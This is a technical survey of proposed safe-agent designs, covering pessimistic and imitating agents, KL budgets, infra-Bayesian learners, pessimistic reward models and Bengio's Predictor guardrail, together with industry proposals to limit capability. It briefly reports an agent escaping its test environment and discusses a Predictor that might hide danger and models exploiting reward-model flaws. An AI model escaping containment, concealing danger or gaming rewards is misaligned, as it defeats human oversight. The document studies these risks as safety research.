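Extra pessimism requires surprisingly little extra evidence in this example. Even an agent that ignored no more than a billionth of its belief would need only 26 late deliveries in a row. But this works only because each delivery is evidence for one model and against the other. Ordinary experience is never evidence against a model in which something new leads to disaster. If the best response to the late deliveries is to order from a company that nobody has used before, a very pessimistic agent may fail to solve the problem even if it understands it perfectly.

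The argument is also about a much less cautious agent than the one with the strong safety guarantee, which had to be about 99.9999999% pessimistic in the earlier example with a 20-bit event. Cohen has acknowledged that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become especially superhuman and might even defer at every step.

### When success is the unprecedented event

Neither pessimistic design distinguishes good surprises from bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that this prevents their agent from taking some harmless actions. The agent won't bring about an outcome that requires superhuman skill, because the mentors can't bring it about first.

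Exceptional success is often easy to describe, which makes this problem worse. Consider a very short program that halts the first time a reward exceeds 0.9. If no mentor has ever earned that much and L is large enough, the agent's expected value drops to −1 or less as soon as such a reward arrives. With γ at 0.9, a plan that is certain to earn 0.95 at the next step then has an expected value of at most

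0.1 × 0.95 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.805

The agent would rather go on earning 0.8 in the usual way.

Designers could reduce the problem by using only a few levels of reward, so that mentors sometimes get the highest one. The agent could then outperform them by getting it more often, as in the coin-flip example. A longer run of top rewards than the mentors ever had would still be a new kind of event, but the agent could avoid it with little loss of reward. If the top reward is 1 and the mentors' longest run is twelve, an agent that takes a reward of 0.5 after every twelfth top reward still averages 0.96. Avoiding other records, such as the best average over a thousand steps, could limit the agent more.

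The loss is therefore greatest when doing better requires an action that nobody has taken before, such as giving a patient the first dose of a new drug. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more powerful or more adventurous mentors may help if they can be formally verified as safe. This would work well for a game in which a trustworthy program already plays better than people. For most other work, someone would first have to build a safe, superhuman mentor, which is what the design was supposed to provide.

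A KL budget also limits an agent. Cohen and colleagues note that staying close to a base policy "limits the upside of RL", because it gives up optimal policies. The agent can still use an occasional brilliant idea. With a budget of 10 nats, it can raise the probability of using an idea from one in a trillion under the base policy to about 39%. Being slightly better all the time is harder. If a person picks the better of two options half the time, an agent that always picks it uses 0.69 nats per decision and uses up the 10 nats after 14 decisions.

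### How imitators can exceed one human

A perfect imitator of one person makes that person's mistakes. Even so, developers can get more out of imitators than any person could do.

The simplest way for an imitator to outperform its human mentor is through speed and numbers. An imitator that works 100 times as fast as its mentor does a year's work in under four days. Copies of it can also make many attempts at the same problem. If a person has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem in a day, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing a solution, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. Repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise the right answer.

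Choosing the best of n imitated attempts keeps much of the safety of imitation, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it is for the person. A quantilizer gives the same protection when q is 1/n. With 5,000 attempts, a harmful answer with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt has at most a one-in-200,000 chance of being chosen. But the attempts must stay harmless until someone chooses among them. If every copy acts in the world, people face the consequences of all 5,000 attempts, and the copies may also act together.

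An agent can also imitate many people in a way that cancels out their individual errors. Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move in a position, and the rest are split among several worse moves, each chosen by fewer players. An agent that copies the players' probabilities plays the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays the most common move instead, it plays the best move every time in that position.

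In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a chess model on records of games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When the model nearly always chose the move it assigned the highest probability, it played at a rating of about 1,500. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in its training data. The method can't correct a mistake that most players make. Programs trained by reinforcement learning had beaten the best human players years earlier, so the experiment is interesting only for what it shows about imitation.

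*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two ways in which a model can surpass the people it learned from. It can rely on different experts for different subjects, or combine their knowledge to answer a question that none of them could. In experiments with simulated experts, variety in the training data also helped models surpass the experts.

Always choosing the most common action eliminates actions that people rarely take, including most of the disastrous ones, but it also eliminates rare precautions. If an engineer inspects a valve on a random 10% of visits, an imitator using this method never inspects it. The theorems about the imitator don't cover this method, because the imitator then takes common actions much more often than the mentor does.

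Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious approach, *amplification*, in which many imitators work on one problem. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who divides a hard question into easier ones, passes those to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. Developers train the model to imitate what the person and the copies produce together, which makes the copies better helpers, and then repeat the process. If every question splits into ten, then after three levels of splitting a single answer draws on 1,111 human-sized tasks. In the paper's experiments, a program took the place of the person, and the model learned to solve simple computational problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, without seeing correct solutions to the full problems.

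A person might do each piece of work in such a system, but the system as a whole is not like any person. The imitator's guarantees would compare it with the whole arrangement of a person and their helpers, and there is no historical record of how such an arrangement behaves. Someone who sees only a small piece of a plan may do work they would refuse if they saw the rest. Rare faults also add up. If each piece has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a serious misjudgement, an answer built from 1,111 pieces has about a 10.5% chance of containing at least one.

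### What reinforcement learning adds

Whether developers could rely on imitation alone depends on how much training with rewards improves a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides an unusually clean comparison, because the company rewarded a model it had trained to predict text for correct answers without first showing it worked solutions. On a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%, so cancelling out errors also helps a model that has learned from rewards.

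Some of this gain may come from making good answers more frequent. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with rewards solved more problems on one attempt, but that the original models solved more when they had hundreds of attempts. If a model already finds an answer once in 200 attempts, making it give that answer every time requires a divergence of only 5.3 nats from the original model. A quantilizer, or a checker that sorts through an imitator's attempts, could provide much of the same benefit. The models in the study were much weaker than those of late 2026, and longer training may since have taught models to produce answers they never would have before.

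Comparisons of OpenAI's models suggest that training with rewards contributes a lot to capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but had overall capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, 10 points above GPT-4o. These comparisons don't measure exactly what imitation alone can do, because developers also used rewards to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

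The share seems similar for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated in November 2026 that when reasoning models' ability to predict text stays the same, they improve at 52% of the overall rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So about half the progress came from something other than better prediction. Rewards don't account for all of that half, which can also include gains from longer reasoning and from training on the answers of stronger models, a form of imitation.

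Two mathematical results from autumn 2026 show what could be lost if agents cannot outperform the humans they learn from. In September, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

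The amount of work must explain part of this success. Ten thousand people working for 88 hours would put in about 440 working years. A large enough group of fast imitators might therefore solve some famous problems too, although nobody has tried this with systems that learned only from humans. Mathematicians had been working on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, which suggests that more work of human quality might not have been enough.

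The two pessimistic designs are poorly suited to problems such as finding a new proof. A program can easily detect the first time a proof checker accepts a file with a certain title, so a Golden Handcuffs agent with a large L would be reluctant to cause that event. It also wouldn't expect a mentor to submit the file instead, because it plans as if no mentor would ever take over. Yet finding a proof is one of the safer things a superhuman system could do, since a computer can check the result and the search needs no new powers in the outside world. The agent in a sealed room is better suited to this work because it has no aversion to novelty.

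### Whether developers would accept a limit

A developer that limits its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. If a safe design gives up even part of the gain from rewards, competition will push developers to weaken it by raising the KL budget or lowering L. Customers would notice only that the agents performed better.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company, proposed dealing with this pressure through an agreement to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer must show it has enough safeguards before it passes each one. OpenAI argues that careful developers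 will fall behind without shared rules. It says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, came "at a real competitive cost".

As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. It does suggest a measure, *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's perplexity figures a few days earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

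Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published its figures, offered to work on shared measures and identified three drawbacks of a limit based on prediction. First, the limit excludes whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, so it would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also argued that developers could make their figures look worse without weakening their models, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

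If Cohen and Hutter are right that imitation is the safer method, a limit on perplexity restricts the wrong part of training, because it would limit how well a model can imitate people but leave developers free to reward it for anything. One argument for the limit is that it would also give reinforcement learning a weaker predictor to start from. Ivanov estimates that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the trend in open-weight models also holds for the leading developers. That is far from certain, because a limit would give them a reason to put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

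Kaplan also proposes tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first measure would include the gains from reward training, but it would not show whether a model learned its skills from people or by pursuing reward. An agreement meant to encourage the designs of Cohen and co-authors would also need to measure how far reward training has moved a model away from human behaviour, which neither company has proposed.

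## Whether the designs can be computed and still be safe

The guarantees apply to ideal agents. Before developers could rely on these guarantees, someone would have to build a version of the agents that a computer can run and show that the theorems still apply to it. The theorems rest on assumptions that designers can't check. Even if every assumption holds, the ideal agents need far more computation than any machine could do.

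### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The imitator's theorems assume that one of its models of the mentor is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is infeasible in many contexts. They think it plausible that if the closest model rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they have not proved this.

More data removes disagreement among an imitator's models whether or not any of them is right. Suppose the mentor is a bank clerk who approves 98% of transfers and refuses the 2% in which the customer sounds frightened. The imitator has two models, and neither takes account of how customers sound. One approves 99% of requests at random and the other approves 90%. The first fits the clerk's overall record better, so it gains weight. After about 700 requests, even an α of 10⁻¹⁴ excludes the second model from the top set. With only one model left,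 no disagreement can prompt the imitator to ask for help, so it never asks again and approves 99% of the frightened customers' transfers.

The 2020 pessimistic agent has a similar weakness. A doomed copy of the true environment protects it, and if the true environment is missing from the list, the copy may be missing too. The Golden Handcuffs agent would keep its safety guarantee in that case, but it might never stop handing control to its mentors.

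A universal prior avoids the problem by including every computable hypothesis, but no computer can use it. A smaller list is likely to leave out the truth, especially if the world contains other agents that learn. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains this with the *grain of truth problem*. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain set. A strategy that does well against everything in the set may lie outside it, so Bob may use a strategy that Alice has ruled out. In general, realizability requires an agent to be more expressive than its environment. A real agent's environment would include people, and other AI systems at least as complex as itself.

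### Settings that depend on unknown quantities

The designers also have to choose α, β or L, and the right choice depends on things they don't know. Suppose they think the mentor's policy takes 30 bits to write down. They set α at 2⁻³⁷, which would keep the chance of losing the true policy below 1% if they were right. If the policy actually takes 40 bits, α is eight times the policy's starting weight and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. They could allow for such a mistake by making α a thousand times smaller, but the limit on the mentor's work would then grow about a billionfold.

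Designers of pessimistic agents need to know how long a program would have to be to recognise the disaster. They could find an upper limit on that length by writing such a program. But if they could write a program that recognises every catastrophe, they could penalise catastrophes directly and would have much less need for an agent that is wary of everything new.

The constant C in the condition L ≥ 2^(K + C) depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Part of C is the length of the joining instructions in Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, which the designers could write out and measure once they had chosen a language. If a program needs 100 more bits in one language than in another, its starting weight is 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller in the first. Cohen and colleagues say there are "no clear desiderata" for choosing. A neural network has no built-in language in which to count bits.

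An L that is too large is much easier to notice than one that is too small, because the agent keeps handing over control and its owners will probably complain on the first day. With too small an L, the agent may work very well until it causes a disaster. If designers tune L by trial and error, they will lower it until the agent is useful, and they may see no sign that they have gone too far. The same is true when they raise α or lower β.

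### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory meant to work without assuming realizability. Its hypotheses describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might be that supplier B delivers on time in 70% of cases and supplier A in 60% to 90%, without specifying which figures in that range are more likely. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its worst case, so it picks B. The hypothesis can be true even if A's punctuality varies within the range for reasons the agent could never model.

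The 2020 pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case, but each of its world-models gives exact probabilities, and its top models come to agree about the agent's own behaviour as evidence accumulates. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead allow a range of probabilities that never narrows.

Kosoy and Pathak study this idea in *robust bandits*, in which a learner repeatedly picks from the same options. An imaginary adversary then picks any probabilities of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows. The value of an option is the lowest expected reward that the adversary could give it. If V is the highest such value, the learner's regret over T rounds is

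T × V − expected total reward

In the example, with a reward of 1 for each on-time delivery, V is 0.7. A learner that picks A and happens to make 90% of its deliveries on time has negative regret.

The usual alternative to realizability is to assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best of a fixed set of policies. In bandit problems, regret can then grow with the square root of the number of policies. With 531,441 policies, as in the travel agency simulation, a regret bound of √(number of policies × T), where T is the number of rounds, would be uninformative for the first 531,441 rounds.

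*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) showed that when outcomes and rewards follow certain linear rules, a learner's regret over T rounds need grow no faster than about √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 1,000 over a million rounds. The paper left open whether an efficient program could achieve this. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for one special case and proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so efficient methods for those are very unlikely to exist.

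Their simpler learner, whose regret grows as about T^(2/3), shows how such a method works. It picks one option for a block of rounds (10,000 in a task of a million) and averages the outcomes. If the average doesn't fit its guess about what the true hypothesis allows, it widens the guess. It then picks the option with the best worst case under the new guess. The guess starts too narrow, so the learner overrates an option until the outcomes show how bad it can be.

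This method could be dangerous outside a bandit problem because the first bad outcome might be permanent. An infra-Bayesian agent in the real world would still need something like a mentor to explore for it.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working example for small, repeated decisions. Their agent stores a finite set of evaluators, each of which scores a plan as

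λ × expected return + b

The number λ is the evaluator's scale, and b is the value of possibilities that later observations ruled out. An ordinary Bayesian agent drops those possibilities. Keeping their value helps an infra-Bayesian agent stick to the plan it would have chosen at the start. The infra-Bayesian agent picks the plan whose lowest score is highest.

The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learning agents in an environment where it had no basis for assigning probabilities. It also picked the best strategy in *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible thousand dollars behind. These are toy problems, but in Newcomb's problem the environment depends on what the predictor expects the agent to do, a dependence that standard reinforcement learning leaves out.

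### Limiting the hypotheses to fast programs

The simplest way to make the designs computable is to allow only hypotheses that run within a time limit. The universal prior includes programs that run for a very long time without any output, and no general method can determine whether such a program will ever produce its next prediction. A time limit ensures that the agent gets an answer from every program it allows. Cohen and colleagues point out that their imitator becomes computable if its mentor models are programs whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of their input.

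The 2020 agent's safety theorem already allows for such a limit. If each world-model can use about t² operations for its first t steps, the check for a disaster can use about t operations at step t, which is roughly enough to read the whole history once. The true environment must also fit within the limit, so a tighter limit makes the agent easier to compute but the realizability assumption less plausible.

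Even then, the agent is too slow to use. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that evaluates every possible future up to a certain horizon. With γ at 0.9, it must look 44 steps ahead to estimate values to within 0.01. If there are only two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step can go eight ways, which makes 8⁴⁴ futures, or about 5 × 10³⁹. A computer that examined a billion billion of them per second would need about 170 trillion years to choose one action.

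Finding the top models takes too long as well. The algorithm goes through the models in order of starting weight and can stop only when no unchecked model could belong among the top ones. If each observation contains one unpredictable bit, even the true model's weight (before rescaling) halves at every step. After 100 steps, the algorithm has to check every model with a starting weight above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and there may be more than 10²⁵ of them.

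A theorem that guarantees good performance only in the long run doesn't guarantee a practical algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak point out that a slow learner can count as efficient by postponing its long calculations until it has so much data that the computing time is small in comparison. They therefore require an efficient learner's average regret per round to shrink at a definite rate, but the 2020 agent's performance theorem gives no rate.

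### Ensembles

An *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, is a more practical stand-in for the top set. The imitator could take its minimum over the networks' probabilities. In 2019, Menda and colleagues built an imitator that hands control to its mentor when an ensemble disagrees enough. Cohen and colleagues report that this imitator was more robust, though in an environment that restarts.

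Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse them where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations of the data.

A missing explanation matters much more for a minimum than for an average. Suppose every network in the ensemble gives "send the file" a probability of 0.9, but an explanation missing from the ensemble, with a posterior weight of 5%, gives it 0. Including that explanation would lower the average only to about 0.86, but it would lower the minimum to 0, and the imitator would never send the file by itself.

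If each training run has a 5% chance of finding this explanation, ten runs will all miss it about 60% of the time. The theoretical imitator in the travel agency simulation used models with a relative weight of only 10⁻¹⁴. An ensemble that found models in proportion to their weight would need around 100 trillion networks to have a good chance of including such a model. Both estimates assume that the runs are independent, but Hubinger pointed out that they may not be.

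Developers can search for the crucial hypothesis instead of hoping that a random ensemble contains it. They can train a model to be as pessimistic as possible about the agent's planned actions while still fitting the data. Researchers have used this approach mainly to model rewards.

### Pessimism when learning from fixed data

An agent that learns from a fixed set of data can't test its estimates by trying things, so it tends to pick whatever it overrates most. Suppose 100 answers all have a true value of 0.5, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average, so an agent that picks the answer with the highest estimate will expect about 0.75 and get 0.5. A pessimistic agent lowers its estimates where it has little data, to correct for this error.

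In language model training, the overrated option is often an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models help with this problem. They optimised the language model's answers for the lowest score given by any of several reward models, instead of the score from a single one.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several rules for combining reward models follow from one formula. If β is the strength of the KL penalty and r is a reward model's score, the pessimistic reward is

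−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

Suppose four reward models score an answer at 0.9 and a fifth scores it at 0.1. The plain average is 0.74. The formula gives 0.68 when β is 1 and 0.26 when β is 0.1. As β shrinks to zero, the result approaches the lowest score, 0.1, and as β grows, it approaches the average. So a weaker KL penalty gives the lowest score more influence on the result. A third common rule, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the models, approximates the same formula. But the formula can guard against a bad answer only if at least one of the reward models gives it a low score.

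*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* derives a worst case without an ensemble. It considers every reward model that differs only slightly from the fitted one on ordinary answers, and finds the lowest reward any of them could give. This equals the fitted reward minus a penalty for how unusual the answer is, measured relative to how much ordinary answers vary. If one internal feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 0.1, a shift in the second brings ten times the penalty of an equal shift in the first.

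*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) builds the search for the worst case into training. Its method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts with an ordinary reward model. A language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. Training then lowers the scores of the selected answers relative to those of reference answers. But it also penalises the reward model if it stops predicting the human preferences in the data, so an answer keeps a high score only if those preferences support it.

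Xu and colleagues tested PET on a standard set of summaries. The summaries that the ordinary reward model picked as the best of several beat human-written ones in 32.0% of comparisons, which rose to 39.2% with PET. They then trained a language model on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The model moved far from the original data but still did about as well as or better than several leading methods, including the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues.

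This is good evidence that a pessimistic reward can partly replace a KL penalty and can allow improvements that the penalty would rule out, but not that the penalty is unnecessary for safety. PET's theoretical guarantee compares it only with policies that the data cover, and the data don't cover unprecedented situations. PET also corrects only the highest-scoring of the answers the language model actually generates. If an overrated answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, the search will probably never find it, but later training might. Such an answer would do little harm in a summary.

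### Estimating the probability of harm

Developers could also leave the agent's goal unchanged and check each action before the agent takes it. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, including Cohen, proposed judging an action by the most alarming hypothesis that is still plausible. Suppose three plausible hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and the chance of a chemical leak is 0.1% under the first, 0.2% under the second and 5% under the third. The cautious estimate is 5%. If the true hypothesis is one of the three, the real risk can't be higher. As with the imitator, the difficulty is keeping the true hypothesis among the plausible ones.

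*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper from the *Scientist AI* programme that Bengio leads, suggests a less extreme estimate, which averages the probability of harm over all plausible hypotheses. If two explanations fit the data equally well and one predicts harm, the system should not arbitrarily pick the other. In the leak example, the average is about 0.4%. The average can understate the true risk, but only by a limited factor. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.05, the true risk is at most 20 times the average. An average is also less likely than a worst case to block everything useful.

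*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a safety argument for a system that would produce such estimates. Cohen is again a co-author. The system, called the Predictor, gives the probability that a statement is true, and separate code uses these probabilities to decide what to do. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that the Predictor can learn from what people write without learning to talk like them. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

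A *guardrail* then takes the natural logarithm of the predicted odds of harm from an answer or action and subtracts the same figure for doing nothing. If the chance of harm is one in 1,000 with the action and one in 10,000 without it, the difference is about 2.3. The system withholds the answer or action if the difference is above a set threshold.

Training might still happen to produce a Predictor that systematically hides danger. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most

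C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones that would score about equally well on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The proof is simple, but it is hard to show that C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that a serious catastrophe would require many coordinated mistakes. If it took 40 underestimates of danger, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 40 would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But one false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, could cause all 40 at once. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from their guarantee. A hidden planner could also coordinate its errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that training doesn't reward such a planner and that coordinated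 errors would make its predictions measurably worse. This is less reassuring if the planner needs to mislead people about only a few rare questions.

The guarantee is also relative to what an ideal reasoner would believe given the same data. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the data contain enough information to recognise a new danger is a separate question. They state what the system for labelling claims and facts must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. Their argument covers only the Predictor, not misuse, deliberately misleading questions or the safety of any agent that people build around it.

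### Do neural networks already approximate the universal prior?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate the universal prior's bias towards short programs. Ebtekar and Cohen cite more recent work in support of this view. They suggest that if it is right, developers may be able to adapt existing methods to build a Golden Handcuffs agent. They also point out that researchers have already trained pessimism into neural networks in a different context.

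A preference for simple explanations could account for good predictions without making the agent as pessimistic as the design requires. The Golden Handcuffs agent must treat ruin as possible at the first sign of something new, but ordinary training doesn't teach a network to do this. Each time the network assigns a 0.2% chance to a ruin that doesn't happen, its prediction scores slightly worse than if it had assigned no chance. Training therefore pushes the estimate towards zero in familiar situations, and nothing ensures that it rises again in new ones.

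Developers could try to teach the doubts directly. Cohen and colleagues mention work from 2024 in which Grau-Moya and others trained a network to have a bias towards short programs. A similar project might generate huge numbers of artificial environments, some of which turn bad when a simple event occurs. But if a particular event takes 20 bits to specify, only about one environment in a million would turn bad because of it. The network would have to learn from other examples to be wary of simple new events in general, and then do the same in a world much more complicated than its training environments. An experiment could at least test whether it does this.

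The claim also raises a problem for other designs that use a KL penalty to keep an agent close to an ordinary imitator. As the imitator gets closer to ideal reasoning with the universal prior, the theorem about learned base policies describes it better, and the KL penalty becomes less trustworthy.

### A language model that asks for help

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that there were certainly no state-of-the-art language models trained as pessimistic imitators. They called for "a major industry effort" to produce one and said it might require new ideas. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen still listed computable approximations of their agent as future work. PET and similar methods don't substitute for these designs, because they are pessimistic about how good an answer is rather than about whether a person would have given it, and they don't defer to anyone.

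These designs are hard to apply to language models, partly because a model makes hundreds of small choices in each answer, many of them about harmless wording. Suppose an imitator uses two networks whose probabilities for each token typically differ by 1%, in one direction or the other. If it always uses the lower probability, it defers to the mentor on about 0.5% of tokens. It then has only about an 8% chance of finishing a 500-token answer without help, and the mentor would often have to supply a single word in the middle of a sentence.

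Developers could reduce this problem by treating the whole answer as one action. One network would write a draft, and the imitator would calculate the probability that each network would write that draft. It would keep the draft with a probability equal to the lowest of these probabilities divided by that of the network that wrote it, and otherwise ask the mentor to write the answer. The imitator would then give each answer exactly the lowest probability that any network gives it. Small differences between the networks over wording partly cancel out, so with the same two networks, the imitator would finish about 91% of its answers alone.

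If one of the networks matched the mentor exactly, the imitator would still never give any particular answer by itself more often than the mentor would. But the theorem's limit on the mentor's work would become useless, because it grows with the number of possible actions, which here is the astronomical number of possible answers. Two networks, or even two thousand, might also all leave out the explanation that would have made the imitator stop and ask the mentor.
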